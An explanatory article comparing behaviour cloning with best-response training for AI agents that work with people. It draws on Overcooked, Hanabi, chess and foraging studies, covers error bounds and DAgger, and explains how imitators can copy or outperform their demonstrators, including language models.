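# Imitating People or Planning Around Them: Behaviour Cloning and Best-Response Training

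## Two uses for a record of human behaviour

Researchers who build AI systems to work alongside people often begin with a record of what people did, such as game logs that list each situation and the action the player took. They can use this record in two ways. Behaviour cloning trains the system to do what the recorded people did. The alternative is to train a model that predicts what a person will do, then train a separate agent to take the actions that work best alongside that predicted person. Game theorists call this agent a best response. Both methods can start from the same data, but they treat mistakes in it differently. People tend to repeat their mistakes, and a cloned agent learns to make them too, while a best-response agent learns to expect them and act accordingly.

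Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. In one illustration, the human cook stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the AI cook faces a pot that still needs onions. The layout gives the human an advantage in placing onions and the AI an advantage in delivering soup, so the best plan is for the human to add an onion and the AI to deliver. But the human seems about to pick up a plate, which is the second-best option, since the soup will still reach the counter.

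Suppose this person nearly always goes for a plate, and the people in the records did the same from either side of the kitchen. An agent that copies them also goes for a plate, so both cooks go to serve the same soup while the other pot stays half full. An agent that assumes a perfect partner makes the same move for a different reason. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the agent expects the human to turn round and fetch an onion, so it keeps going towards its own dish dispenser. An agent that plans around the habit leaves the soup to the human and fetches onions.

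*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports this last behaviour in trials of the same kitchen game with real people. An agent that predicted the human's delivery could prepare onions for the next pot instead of duplicating the work. In all five kitchens, the version that predicted its partner and chose its actions accordingly had a higher average reward than the version without prediction. Statistical tests supported most of the paper's comparisons.

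### The terms, in a small example

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and π_H is the real human's policy. A *demonstrator* is a person whose recorded actions serve as training data. The *reward* is the number of points earned in the game. The kitchen is a *common-payoff game*, meaning that all players receive the same reward. The *team score* J(π, π') is the average total reward per game when an agent with policy π plays beside a partner with policy π'. Behaviour is *suboptimal* if it scores less than the best available behaviour would. This depends on the measure used, so a cook who carries plates because they enjoy it may score less without making a mistake by their own standards.

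Here is the kitchen scene cut down to a single choice. The points are invented for illustration.

| | Person fetches a plate | Person adds an onion |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fetches a plate** | 4 | 10 |
| **Agent adds an onion** | 7 | 3 |

The best cell is the 10, where each cook does the job the layout favours. But the person fetches a plate nine times out of ten.

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues gave their model a description of the kitchen, and it output a probability for each of six actions (moving in one of four directions, waiting, and "interact"). Training then raised the probability of the action the human had taken. The resulting policy is called a *clone*. A perfect clone of the recorded cooks fetches a plate nine times in ten. Paired with the real person, it earns 4.8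 points on average, the same as two such people would earn together.

A *partner model*, written π̂_H, is a policy that stands in for the human during training. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, define the *best response* to a fixed partner as the policy that earns the highest expected reward when paired with that partner:

BR(π̂_H) = the policy π that maximises J(π, π̂_H)

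With an accurate partner model, fetching a plate earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 on average, and adding an onion earns 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6. The best response is therefore to add an onion every time, which the recorded people rarely did. The prediction need not be exact, because adding an onion is the better choice whenever the person fetches a plate more than 70 per cent of the time. A model that predicted 75 per cent would produce the same agent.

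*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself as partners or opponents. If that training goes well here, the copies settle on the 10-point arrangement, in which the agent fetches the plate because it can rely on its partner for the onion. Paired with the real person, this agent earns 4.6 points, slightly less than the clone. Self-play can be read as best-response training with an unstated assumption that the partner is another copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues give much the same explanation for why self-play agents do poorly with people, which is that the agents are in effect using a bad model of the human.

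Self-play has nonetheless produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games, and Carroll and colleagues explain why an inaccurate model of the human does no harm there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent prepares for the strongest reply, so it benefits if its opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the agent chooses a branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, the human errs, and the agent gets 7. When the two players share a payoff, a human mistake hurts the whole team, especially if the agent's plan left no room for one. In their example of this case, the agent goes for a branch worth 8 points if the human plays correctly, but the human errs and the team gets 1, the lowest possible score.

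### The clone as agent and the clone as partner

A clone is a policy, and how it is built does not determine how it is used. Carroll and colleagues let a clone play as the AI cook, and they also used it as the human cook while they trained a different agent to play with it. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call the second arrangement "behavioral cloning play" in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

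A clone used as the agent repeats the demonstrator's errors, while an agent trained with the clone as its partner learns to plan around them. In the small example, the same statistic, nine plates in ten, yields an agent worth 4.8 in the first use and 6.6 in the second. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, draw the same contrast in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They write that human datasets often contain mistakes and that cloning "inevitably suffers" from training on them, whereas a best response to the clone is optimal if the clone models the human perfectly.

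The right data therefore depend on how the model will be used. Removing bad play from the record makes sense for a clone that will act, but it can harm a partner model. If the plate-fetching episodes are deleted from the kitchen data, the model predicts that the person will add an onion. The best response to that prediction is to fetch a plate, and the agent's score returns to 4.6 points because the person's behaviour has not changed. Carroll and colleagues discarded recorded games in which the pair scored below roughly what one cook could manage alone. This is a reasonable guard against participants who were not trying, but it also makes the model of little use for predicting partners who really are that weak.

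The condition "given a perfect model" matters a good deal because a clone reproduces some of the demonstrator's mistakes and adds others that no demonstrator made. Accurately reproduced mistakes help the agent plan, but the added ones lead it to plan around habits that the real person does not have. Hu and colleagues note that clones often play noticeably worse than the average of the people whose games they were trained on, so the model may never represent a strong human partner.

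Clones are also used to test agents. Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Carroll and colleagues divided their recorded games into two halves and trained a clone on each. They made one clone available during the agent's training and held back the other as a *human proxy*, a partner model that replaces real people in tests. A score "with the human proxy" therefore comes from games with a program that cannot adjust to the agent as a person might.

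### Three standards of success

An agent could be "good with people" by any of three measures, each of which gives a different number in the small example.

- The **human score**, J(π_H, π_H), is what two people earn together. Here it is 4.8.
- The **best-response score**, the maximum of J(π, π_H) over all policies π, is the most that any agent can earn beside this person. Here it is 6.6.
- The **perfect-partner score**, the maximum of J(π, π') over both policies, is the most that any pair can earn. Here it is 10.

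The best-response score cannot fall below the human score, because the agent can always behave exactly like a human. It also cannot exceed the perfect-partner score, where the partner is free to improve too. Planning around the person can raise the score from 4.8 to 6.6, but no agent can raise it further towards 10 while the person keeps the habit.

Cloning aims at the human score. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that a cloned agent is generally not meant to outperform the expert it imitates, though they list exceptions. Best-response training aims at the best-response score. Self-play aims at the perfect-partner score, but reaching it does not guarantee a good score with any other partner. Strouse and colleagues describe agents trained through self-play as brittle and stubborn collaborators, because they have only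 had to coordinate with themselves.

Results are easy to misread because neither the score of two humans nor that of two copies of the agent shows how well the agent could do with a particular human partner. A human-agent team can beat two humans and still fall well short of that level, or reach it while scoring far less than two copies of the agent. For their simulated tests, Carroll and colleagues estimated the best-response score by training an agent directly with the human proxy it would later be tested with. This "gold standard" was lower than the score of self-play agents paired with themselves, which they attribute to the proxy's suboptimal play. Comparing an agent with the self-play score alone would have counted its partner's mistakes against it.

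The standards can differ widely in chess. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes team games in which a strong program and a weak one share each side. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and partners may not consult. The weak partner was Maia, a clone of players at around the 20th percentile on an online chess site. The opposing team paired Maia with Leela, a strong program that learned ordinary chess by self-play. One of the paper's agents had models of all the other players and chose each move by averaging its winning chances over who might make the next two moves. With Maia as its partner, this agent took 66.5 per cent of the points against Leela and Maia, but it took 14 per cent in ordinary one-on-one chess against Leela.

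So the weaker chess player was the better teammate. Hamade and colleagues also used Maia, the clone, as the agent in place of the strong program, and this did not produce the advantage, so neither weakness alone nor similarity to the partner explains the result. They mention a human parallel from "hand and brain" chess, in which one teammate names the type of piece and the other chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that with a weaker partner he often picks inferior moves that suit that partner better. The agent scored its 66.5 per cent under favourable conditions, because its partner was a program that it had access to when it planned.

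The human score and the best-response score are both calculated for a fixed π_H, but people learn. Carroll and colleagues saw participants work out an agent's peculiar routines during a game and get out of its way. This helped the self-play agents most, because their routines were the most peculiar. If the partner learns, part of the gap between 6.6 and 10 may close without any change to the agent.

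### What each method needs

Behaviour cloning needs recorded situations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. It needs no reward and no way of playing the game during training, so it takes few resources and can be used where nobody can say precisely what counts as success. But without a reward, the basic training procedure doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Best-response training needs a reward to define which actions work best. It also needs an environment where the agent can try actions with a partner and observe the results. This is usually a simulator of the task with a partner model inside it. Training with the actual person is possible in principle, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method usually used, often takes thousands or millions of steps. Yang and colleagues call it unfeasible to train a neural-network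 agent with a human fully in the loop. In the simulator, the partner is a moving part of the agent's environment, alongside objects such as the pot and the dish dispenser.

If that partner model is a clone, the developer needs the records, the reward and the simulator. The set of records can be small. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recorded games for each kitchen layout, and Strouse and colleagues used five, though Strouse and colleagues still describe collecting human data as onerous and expensive and raise possible privacy concerns. A developer can also do without records and assume a partner model, such as a hand-written rule or a collection of self-play agents. The planning works the same way, and its value with a real person depends on how closely that person resembles the assumed partner.

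## How behaviour cloning copies mistakes and adds new ones

Because behaviour cloning uses no reward, its training formula measures only how well a policy predicts the record. For each recorded situation s and action a, the policy's penalty is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that action. The penalty is zero when the policy was certain of the recorded action, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*, also known as the log loss:

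L(π) = average over the record of −log π(a | s)

This loss is very widely used in practice, including to train language models to predict text (Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024).

Now suppose the record is so long that, in each situation, the actions appear in proportion to the person's own probabilities, π_H(a | s). The loss in that situation then splits into two parts, with each sum running over the possible actions:

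−Σ π_H(a | s) log π(a | s) = −Σ π_H(a | s) log π_H(a | s) + Σ π_H(a | s) log [π_H(a | s) / π(a | s)]

The part that contains only π_H measures how unpredictable the person is, and training cannot change it. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from π_H. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The policy with the lowest possible loss is therefore the demonstrator's own. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) defines cloning directly as minimising this divergence.

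The cook who fetches a plate nine times out of ten gives these losses, using natural logarithms:

| Policy's probability of fetching a plate | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (always adds an onion) | infinite |
| 0.1 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

Always adding an onion is the best response to this cook, but it has the highest cross-entropy loss of any policy in the table because it gives zero probability to what the person usually did. The loss doesn't take points into account, so the same record would produce the same clone even if a delivery lost 20 points instead of earning them.

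A perfect clone that takes the demonstrator's place therefore scores the same as the demonstrator, on average. Foster and colleagues' guarantees likewise limit how far the clone can score below an "expert", who doesn't have to be good.

### Slips, habits and mixed records

Cloning turns all kinds of human error into probabilities. A *random slip* is an action the person did not intend, such as pressing left instead of right about one time in fifty. The clone learns to press left with a probability of 0.02. A *systematic bias* is an error the person tends to repeat in the same situation, like the plate habit, and it becomes the clone's most probable action. Making the clone always take its most probable action would remove the slip, but it would also make the plate error happen every time instead of nine times in ten.

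Most records come from several people, who differ in skill. Suppose half the moves recorded in some situation come from experts who always find the right action, and half come from novices who find it half the time. The clone finds it 75 per cent of the time, though nobody in the record plays like that. In general, the clone's policy is a weighted average:

π(a | s) = Σ P(k | s) π_k(a | s)

Here π_k is the policy of group k, and P(k | s) is the share of the moves in situation s that came from that group. The weights P(k | s) vary with the situation. If experts never get into a certain bad position, all the recorded moves from it are novices' moves, and a clone that ends up there will play like a novice.

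Slips in a record are hard to correct for, even when the learner knows they are there. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a clean expert whose recorded actions contain noise at a known rate η. A version of cloning that corrects for the noise recovers the clean expert with enough data, but the bound on its error contains the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps in the task. For a task of 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 when the noise rate is 1 per cent and about 46,000 when it is 10 per cent. The paper also proves that no learner can avoid this exponential growth using the recordings alone. The growth reflects how rarely a long run is free of slips. With 10 per cent noise, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 has none, so the record contains very little of what the clean expert would do late in the task.

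### Errors that no demonstrator made

Real records are finite, so a clone sometimes takes an action the demonstrator would not have taken. That action can lead to a situation the record barely covers, where the clone is more likely to make further errors. This difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data is called *distribution shift*.

The damage depends on how long the task is. Suppose a clone disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator meets, and can lose at most one point at each step. Over T steps, the clone has about εT chances to go wrong. In the worst case, each of them ruins all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, so the total loss is at most εT². In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the loss can grow quadratically in this way. If the clone can instead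 recover from any mistake after losing a small fixed number of points, the loss grows only in proportion to εT.

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the expected number of lost steps works out as follows.

| Steps in the task | Clone recovers at once | First mistake ruins that step and all later ones | εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

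In the third column, a step counts as good if the clone has made no mistake so far. The probability of this at step t is 0.99^t. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives 62.8 good steps on average, so the clone loses about 37. For short tasks, doubling the length almost quadruples the loss. The growth slows for longer tasks, because the clone cannot lose more steps than the task has.

Xu and colleagues proved a similar quadratic bound for tasks with no fixed end, in which a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The *effective horizon* 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. They also analysed generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to reach situations and take actions in the same proportions as the demonstrator. Its loss grows only linearly with the effective horizon, but the learner has to act in the environment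 during training, and it is still trained to copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Asking the demonstrator again

A person who drifts off course usually knows how to get back, but a record of good driving contains few examples of getting back. The method known as DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects those examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, and Santana (2025), in the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes it as the interactive extension of behaviour cloning. It works like this:

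1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the full dataset, train again on all of it, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the learner meets. Ross and colleagues prove that one of the resulting policies falls short of the demonstrator by at most about uεT, where ε is now the error rate in those situations and u is the largest shortfall a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action does lasting damage that the demonstrator cannot undo, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

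In a test of DAgger on a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering on a track floating in space. The policy trained by plain behaviour cloning kept falling off, and more demonstration laps did not help, because they were all much alike and did not show how to recover. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some way off, so the clone never learned what to do when it was right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger added those positions to its training data, and with its best version Mario travelled about 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300. The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent accuracy, because a wrong prediction there only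 meant that the next prediction relied on a mislabelled previous letter.

DAgger corrects the errors that cloning adds by supplying the right answers for situations missing from the record. It can't correct the demonstrator's own mistakes, because it treats whatever the demonstrator would do as right. If the cook from the kitchen example labels a thousand more scenes of the same kind, about 900 of the labels will be "fetch a plate". The guarantee has the same limit, because even if ε falls to zero, the learner still loses as much to the demonstrator's habits as the demonstrator does.

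Random slips are a partial exception. A slip during a recorded run changes every situation that follows, whereas a slip made while labelling the learner's run spoils only one label. For noisy experts, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* argues for on-policy distillation, in which the expert gives feedback on the learner's own runs. This works only if the errors can be treated as noise, and when the same error appears in nine-tenths of the labels, it looks like the intended action.

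### How much the length of the task matters

The εT² bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues asked instead how many recorded runs a clone needs as the task gets longer, and their answer is kinder to cloning. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that training with the log loss produces a clone whose expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

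8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded runs, R is the most reward that a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. T does not appear. If the only reward is a single prize at the end, R stays fixed and the length of the task makes no difference to the bound. If each step can earn a point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

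The proof compares whole runs. A clone and a demonstrator behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is acting. Multiplying this chance by R gives an upper limit on how much worse the clone does than the demonstrator. Training with log loss keeps the chance low however long the runs are.

In the worked example, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63 per cent. If the task and the recordings both double in length and this chance stays the same, the error rate per step must have fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The clone then loses about 74 of the 200 steps, twice as many as before. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would have lost 114.

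Foster and colleagues' result holds only if one of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. To keep |Π| small, the clone must also use the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger regains its advantage.

People are harder to copy because they don't always act the same way twice. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator acts partly at random and there is a reward at every step, the number of recorded runs may have to grow with T², even if the learner can ask for more labels. The learner needs fewer runs if the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the final score.

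In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the clones worse relative to the demonstrator. But those demonstrators were trained programs, and later work has found conditions in which length does matter. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the task from 50 to 450 steps with a learner that saw less than its expert. The clone's shortfall depended strongly on the number of steps, and DAgger's less so. The paper suggests that the main cause may be *misspecification* (no policy available to the learner matches the expert) rather than a shortage of data. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites research showing that misspecification limits what a learner can get from recordings even in a one-step task.

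*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that theory built on discrete actions is ill-suited to robots that choose continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, because matching an expert's exact force is not feasible. It cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in such tasks can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the worst case is evidently not typical. For a new task, a developer would have to measure how errors grow by running the clone for longer and longer periods.

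### When the demonstrator knows more than the learner

Copying can fail even if the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with four doors. One door opens with a long code and gives 1 point. The other three need no code, but only one of them gives 2 points, while the other two each lose the player 2 points. The good door changes every game. A demonstrator who knows which door is good opens it at once and gets 2 points. The learner cannot see which door is good, and the record shows each of the three opened equally often, so it picks among them at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. Without the demonstrator's knowledge, the best plan is to work out the code and take the 1 point, but the demonstrator never does this. Weihs and colleagues prove that when a clone lacks information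 the demonstrator has, it learns the average of what the demonstrator does across all the situations that look the same to the clone. Asking for more labels would not help, since the demonstrator would keep using information the learner cannot see. Their method copies the demonstrator where the learner has enough information to do so and learns from reward elsewhere.

### Human foragers and their clones

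*Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance on a virtual foraging task* (Giammarino, Dunne and colleagues, 2022) compared clones with the people they copied. Five volunteers walked around a virtual field, 160 metres on each side, collecting as many coins as they could in eight minutes. Of the 325 coins, 225 lay in four clusters and the rest were scattered at random, which the volunteers had to discover for themselves. After a day of practice, each volunteer did ten more runs, and these 50 runs were the training data. On average the volunteers collected 244 coins, or 75 per cent, so they were good demonstrators but some way from perfect.

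The researchers trained a separate clone on each run because they found a combined dataset "too noisy to be beneficial". Each clone received its position, whether there was a coin within 8 metres, and the direction of the nearest visible coin, and chose one of eight directions to move in. The researchers repeated the training with eight random starting points and tested each clone ten times. Several clones did well, but none of the 50 matched the human results, and the paper concludes that passive imitation "substantially underperforms humans".

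A perfect copy would have scored about as well as the person, so the shortfall must come from something other than the foragers' own mistakes. It may come from distribution shift, from the small amount of data in a single run, or from the information gap, since the volunteers could remember where they had been and the clones had no memory. The study does not separate these causes, but it narrows them down by showing that the network and its inputs were good enough for human-level foraging. When the researchers continued training the same 50 networks with coins as the reward, 39 overtook the human average and 31 overtook the person they had copied.

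Training on reward alone did not reach the human score either, and networks that started from scratch were still far below it after the ten million steps allowed. The other networks started from copied behaviour, which gave them a sensible way to explore. This mattered because most steps earn no reward.

### Copied errors in language models

The first stage of training a language model is behaviour cloning of the people who wrote its training text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the loss is the same cross-entropy. If people often write something false or write code with a particular bug, a model that does the same gets a lower loss.

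Two papers from 2021 tested whether language models copy people's mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI found that their Codex models completed programs less well when the example code in the prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was correct, even when instructed to write correct code. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people.

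In both papers, the problem tended to be worse in larger models. This fits the weighted average for mixed records fairly well. Buggy code is more likely to have come from a weaker programmer, so an accurate prediction of what comes next contains more bugs. Larger models generally predict text better, so they pick up on this more reliably. That also makes the trend hard to explain as a result of poor learning.

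*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on code with a history of bugs. Training data can contain both the original code and its later correction, but the cloning loss does not mark which version is the correction. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 had to complete code that programmers had since fixed, and it reproduced the original faulty call.

GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025, so these results do not give the error rate of an assistant released in 2026. Developers now follow the copying stage with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for code that passes its tests or for a correct answer. The cross-entropy loss does not measure whether the output is correct, so this later training may help a current model avoid a bug that the copying stage made likely. The extent depends on whether the reward covers that error. If the tests never run the faulty line, the reward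 does not train the model to stop writing it.

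## When an imitator outperforms the people it copies

A perfect clone performs as well as its demonstrator on average if it picks actions at random with the demonstrator's probabilities. Many systems instead always take the policy's most probable action, called the *greedy choice*. This can make the clone much better or much worse than the people it learned from.

In a given position, players might find the right move 60 per cent of the time and choose each of two wrong moves 20 per cent of the time. A clone that samples its moves is then right 60 per cent of the time, while a greedy clone with the same training, which always plays the most likely move, is right every time. But if 60 per cent of the recorded moves are the same wrong move and the other 40 per cent are right, the sampling clone is right 40 per cent of the time and the greedy clone is always wrong.

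The *temperature*, τ, adjusts how the system chooses, from sampling to greedy choice. The system raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature close to zero amounts to greedy choice. The table gives the clone's chance of choosing the right move.

| Temperature | Right move 60%, two wrong moves 20% each | Right move 40%, one wrong move 60% |
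|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Greedy choice works like a vote, and the right move needs only more votes than any single wrong one. It could win with 20 per cent of the votes if the other 80 per cent were spread evenly over 16 mistakes. Independent errors split the vote and cancel out. When people share an error, like the plate habit in the kitchen example, their votes go to the same wrong move, and greedy choice strengthens it.

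The 60 per cent figure could describe one player who makes a mistake four times in ten, or a group in which six players in ten always know the right move. A greedy clone outplays the single player but only equals those six. It can beat the best member of a group over a whole game only if different people make mistakes in different positions.

### Chess players under a rating cap

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the title word for a model that scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot achieve this if k experts contribute equally to the data in every situation. The clone's policy is then the plain average of theirs, so its expected reward R is the average of their rewards, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

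R(clone) = (1/k) Σ R(expert i) ≤ max R(expert i)

Their main theorem is that the clone beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, its greedy version does. They prove that the greedy version wins in two cases. In the first, a single expert acts at random some fixed fraction of the time and perfectly otherwise. In the second, each expert plays perfectly in one part of the game and at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of these parts. Because the errors are random, the right action is always the most common one. The proofs also assume unlimited data and experts who all meet the same range of situations.

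To test the theory, the researchers trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, drawn from about a billion human chess games on the website Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It was not given the board position, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated each model based on 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

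At a temperature of 0.001, the model capped at 1,000 reached a rating of roughly 1,450 to 1,500, and the model capped at 1,300 reached about 1,500. Both beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1,500 did not beat its cap.

The researchers also used Stockfish to judge moves by the model capped at 1,000. They compared three temperatures, using positions from 100 games against Stockfish's weakest level.

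| Temperature | Average estimated chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain is only about two percentage points because most positions gained little, though some gained more than five points. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weaker players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment, and that lowering the temperature removes the blunder if the players blunder in different ways.

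They suggest that the 1,500 model failed because its data were less varied. In their view, a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player with added noise, but a 1,500 player does not play like a 2,000 player with added noise. They found some support for this, since players' choices in the same position varied less as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions that came up often, such as openings. Another explanation is that 1,500 may be about the limit for a network of this size that isn't shown the board, since both successful models ended up near that rating. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

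Zhang and colleagues report that the only gain they found in the models was the removal of errors. They found no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

### Experts who know different things

A follow-up by some of the same researchers tested the voting effect on facts instead of chess moves. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. Each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent.

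The experiment made the false beliefs independent by design. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote will not always help. The TruthfulQA questions are based on shared misconceptions, and a model that had learned them would repeat them more consistently at a lower temperature.

A clone that samples its answers, rather than always choosing the most likely one, can also beat its demonstrators if people act more often in the situations they handle well. For example, suppose two experts specialise in different topics, and each is right 90 per cent of the time on their own topic and 30 per cent on the other. Each scores 60 per cent on a test that covers both topics equally. If they contribute equally to the record on both topics, the clone also scores 60 per cent. If each instead writes 80 per cent of the material on their own topic,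 the clone scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 per cent.

This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof, which assumed that experts contribute equal amounts of data in every situation. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the clone can outperform them only if the expert who does better in a situation also tends to supply more of the data for it. In their experiments, models became highly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

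The paper also describes questions that need two facts, each known to a different expert. No single expert can answer such a question, but a model may be able to if it learns both facts in a form it can combine.

### Two copies of a Hanabi player

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only their partner can see. On each turn, a player gives a hint about their partner's cards, discards a card or plays one. The team tries to build a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. Each correct play earns a point, up to 25, but hints are limited, and a third wrong play reduces the score to zero.

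Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. Human pairs in those games averaged 15.88 points. The clone, choosing greedily and playing with a copy of itself, averaged 19.72, with a standard error of 0.10. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score partly to greedy choice.

Hanabi's scoring makes this plausible, because a few careless plays can reduce a team's score to zero. If one game in five ended in zero and the others averaged 19.85 points, the overall average would be 15.88. A clone could then raise the average by almost four points just by avoiding the zeros.

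But two copies of a clone also have the same habits. This matters a lot in Hanabi, because a hint is useful only if the partner understands it as intended. Suppose 60 per cent of players use a hint to mean "play this card" and 40 per cent use it to mean "keep this card". Two people who meet at random agree on the meaning 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Two greedy clones always agree, because both use the more common meaning, but a greedy clone and a randomly chosen person agree only 60 per cent of the time. Some of the advantage over 15.88 could disappear when the clone's partner is a person, and the score of 19.72 does not show how much.

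The clone also beat only the average pair in its training data, which is a weaker result than that of the chess models, which beat the best player in theirs. Hu and colleagues did not filter the games, so the data included both strong and weak pairs. In the team's later trials, experts paired with other experts averaged about 23 points.

### Identifying skill and near misses

Greedy choice treats every recorded action as one vote. If the record also shows who took each action, a learner can give more weight to better players without being told who they are. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model each person as a mixture of ideal play and random play:

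π_i(a | s) = ρ_i π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / |A|

Here π* is the ideal policy, |A| is the number of available actions, and ρ_i is person i's skill, from 0 for random play to 1 for ideal play. Training adjusts the skills and the ideal policy together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions, and the system then acts on its estimate of π*. In the 60–20–20 example, a skill of 0.4 and an ideal policy that always chooses the right move fit the data exactly, since 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6. A skill of 1 and an ideal policy of 60–20–20 fit just as well. The proof that the method finds the true ideal policy therefore needs further assumptions about how skill in one situation relates to skill in others.

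The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings and improved reward by 7 per cent on average. It helped most when few demonstrators were competent. In a simulated game of avoiding obstacles, one demonstrator played well and nine acted almost entirely at random. The method earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for plain cloning. The gain was smaller with human demonstrations of a robot arm placing a nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of better and worse operators, the method had an average success rate of 66.4 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the strongest cloning method. The two methods tied at 78 per cent when they used all the data.

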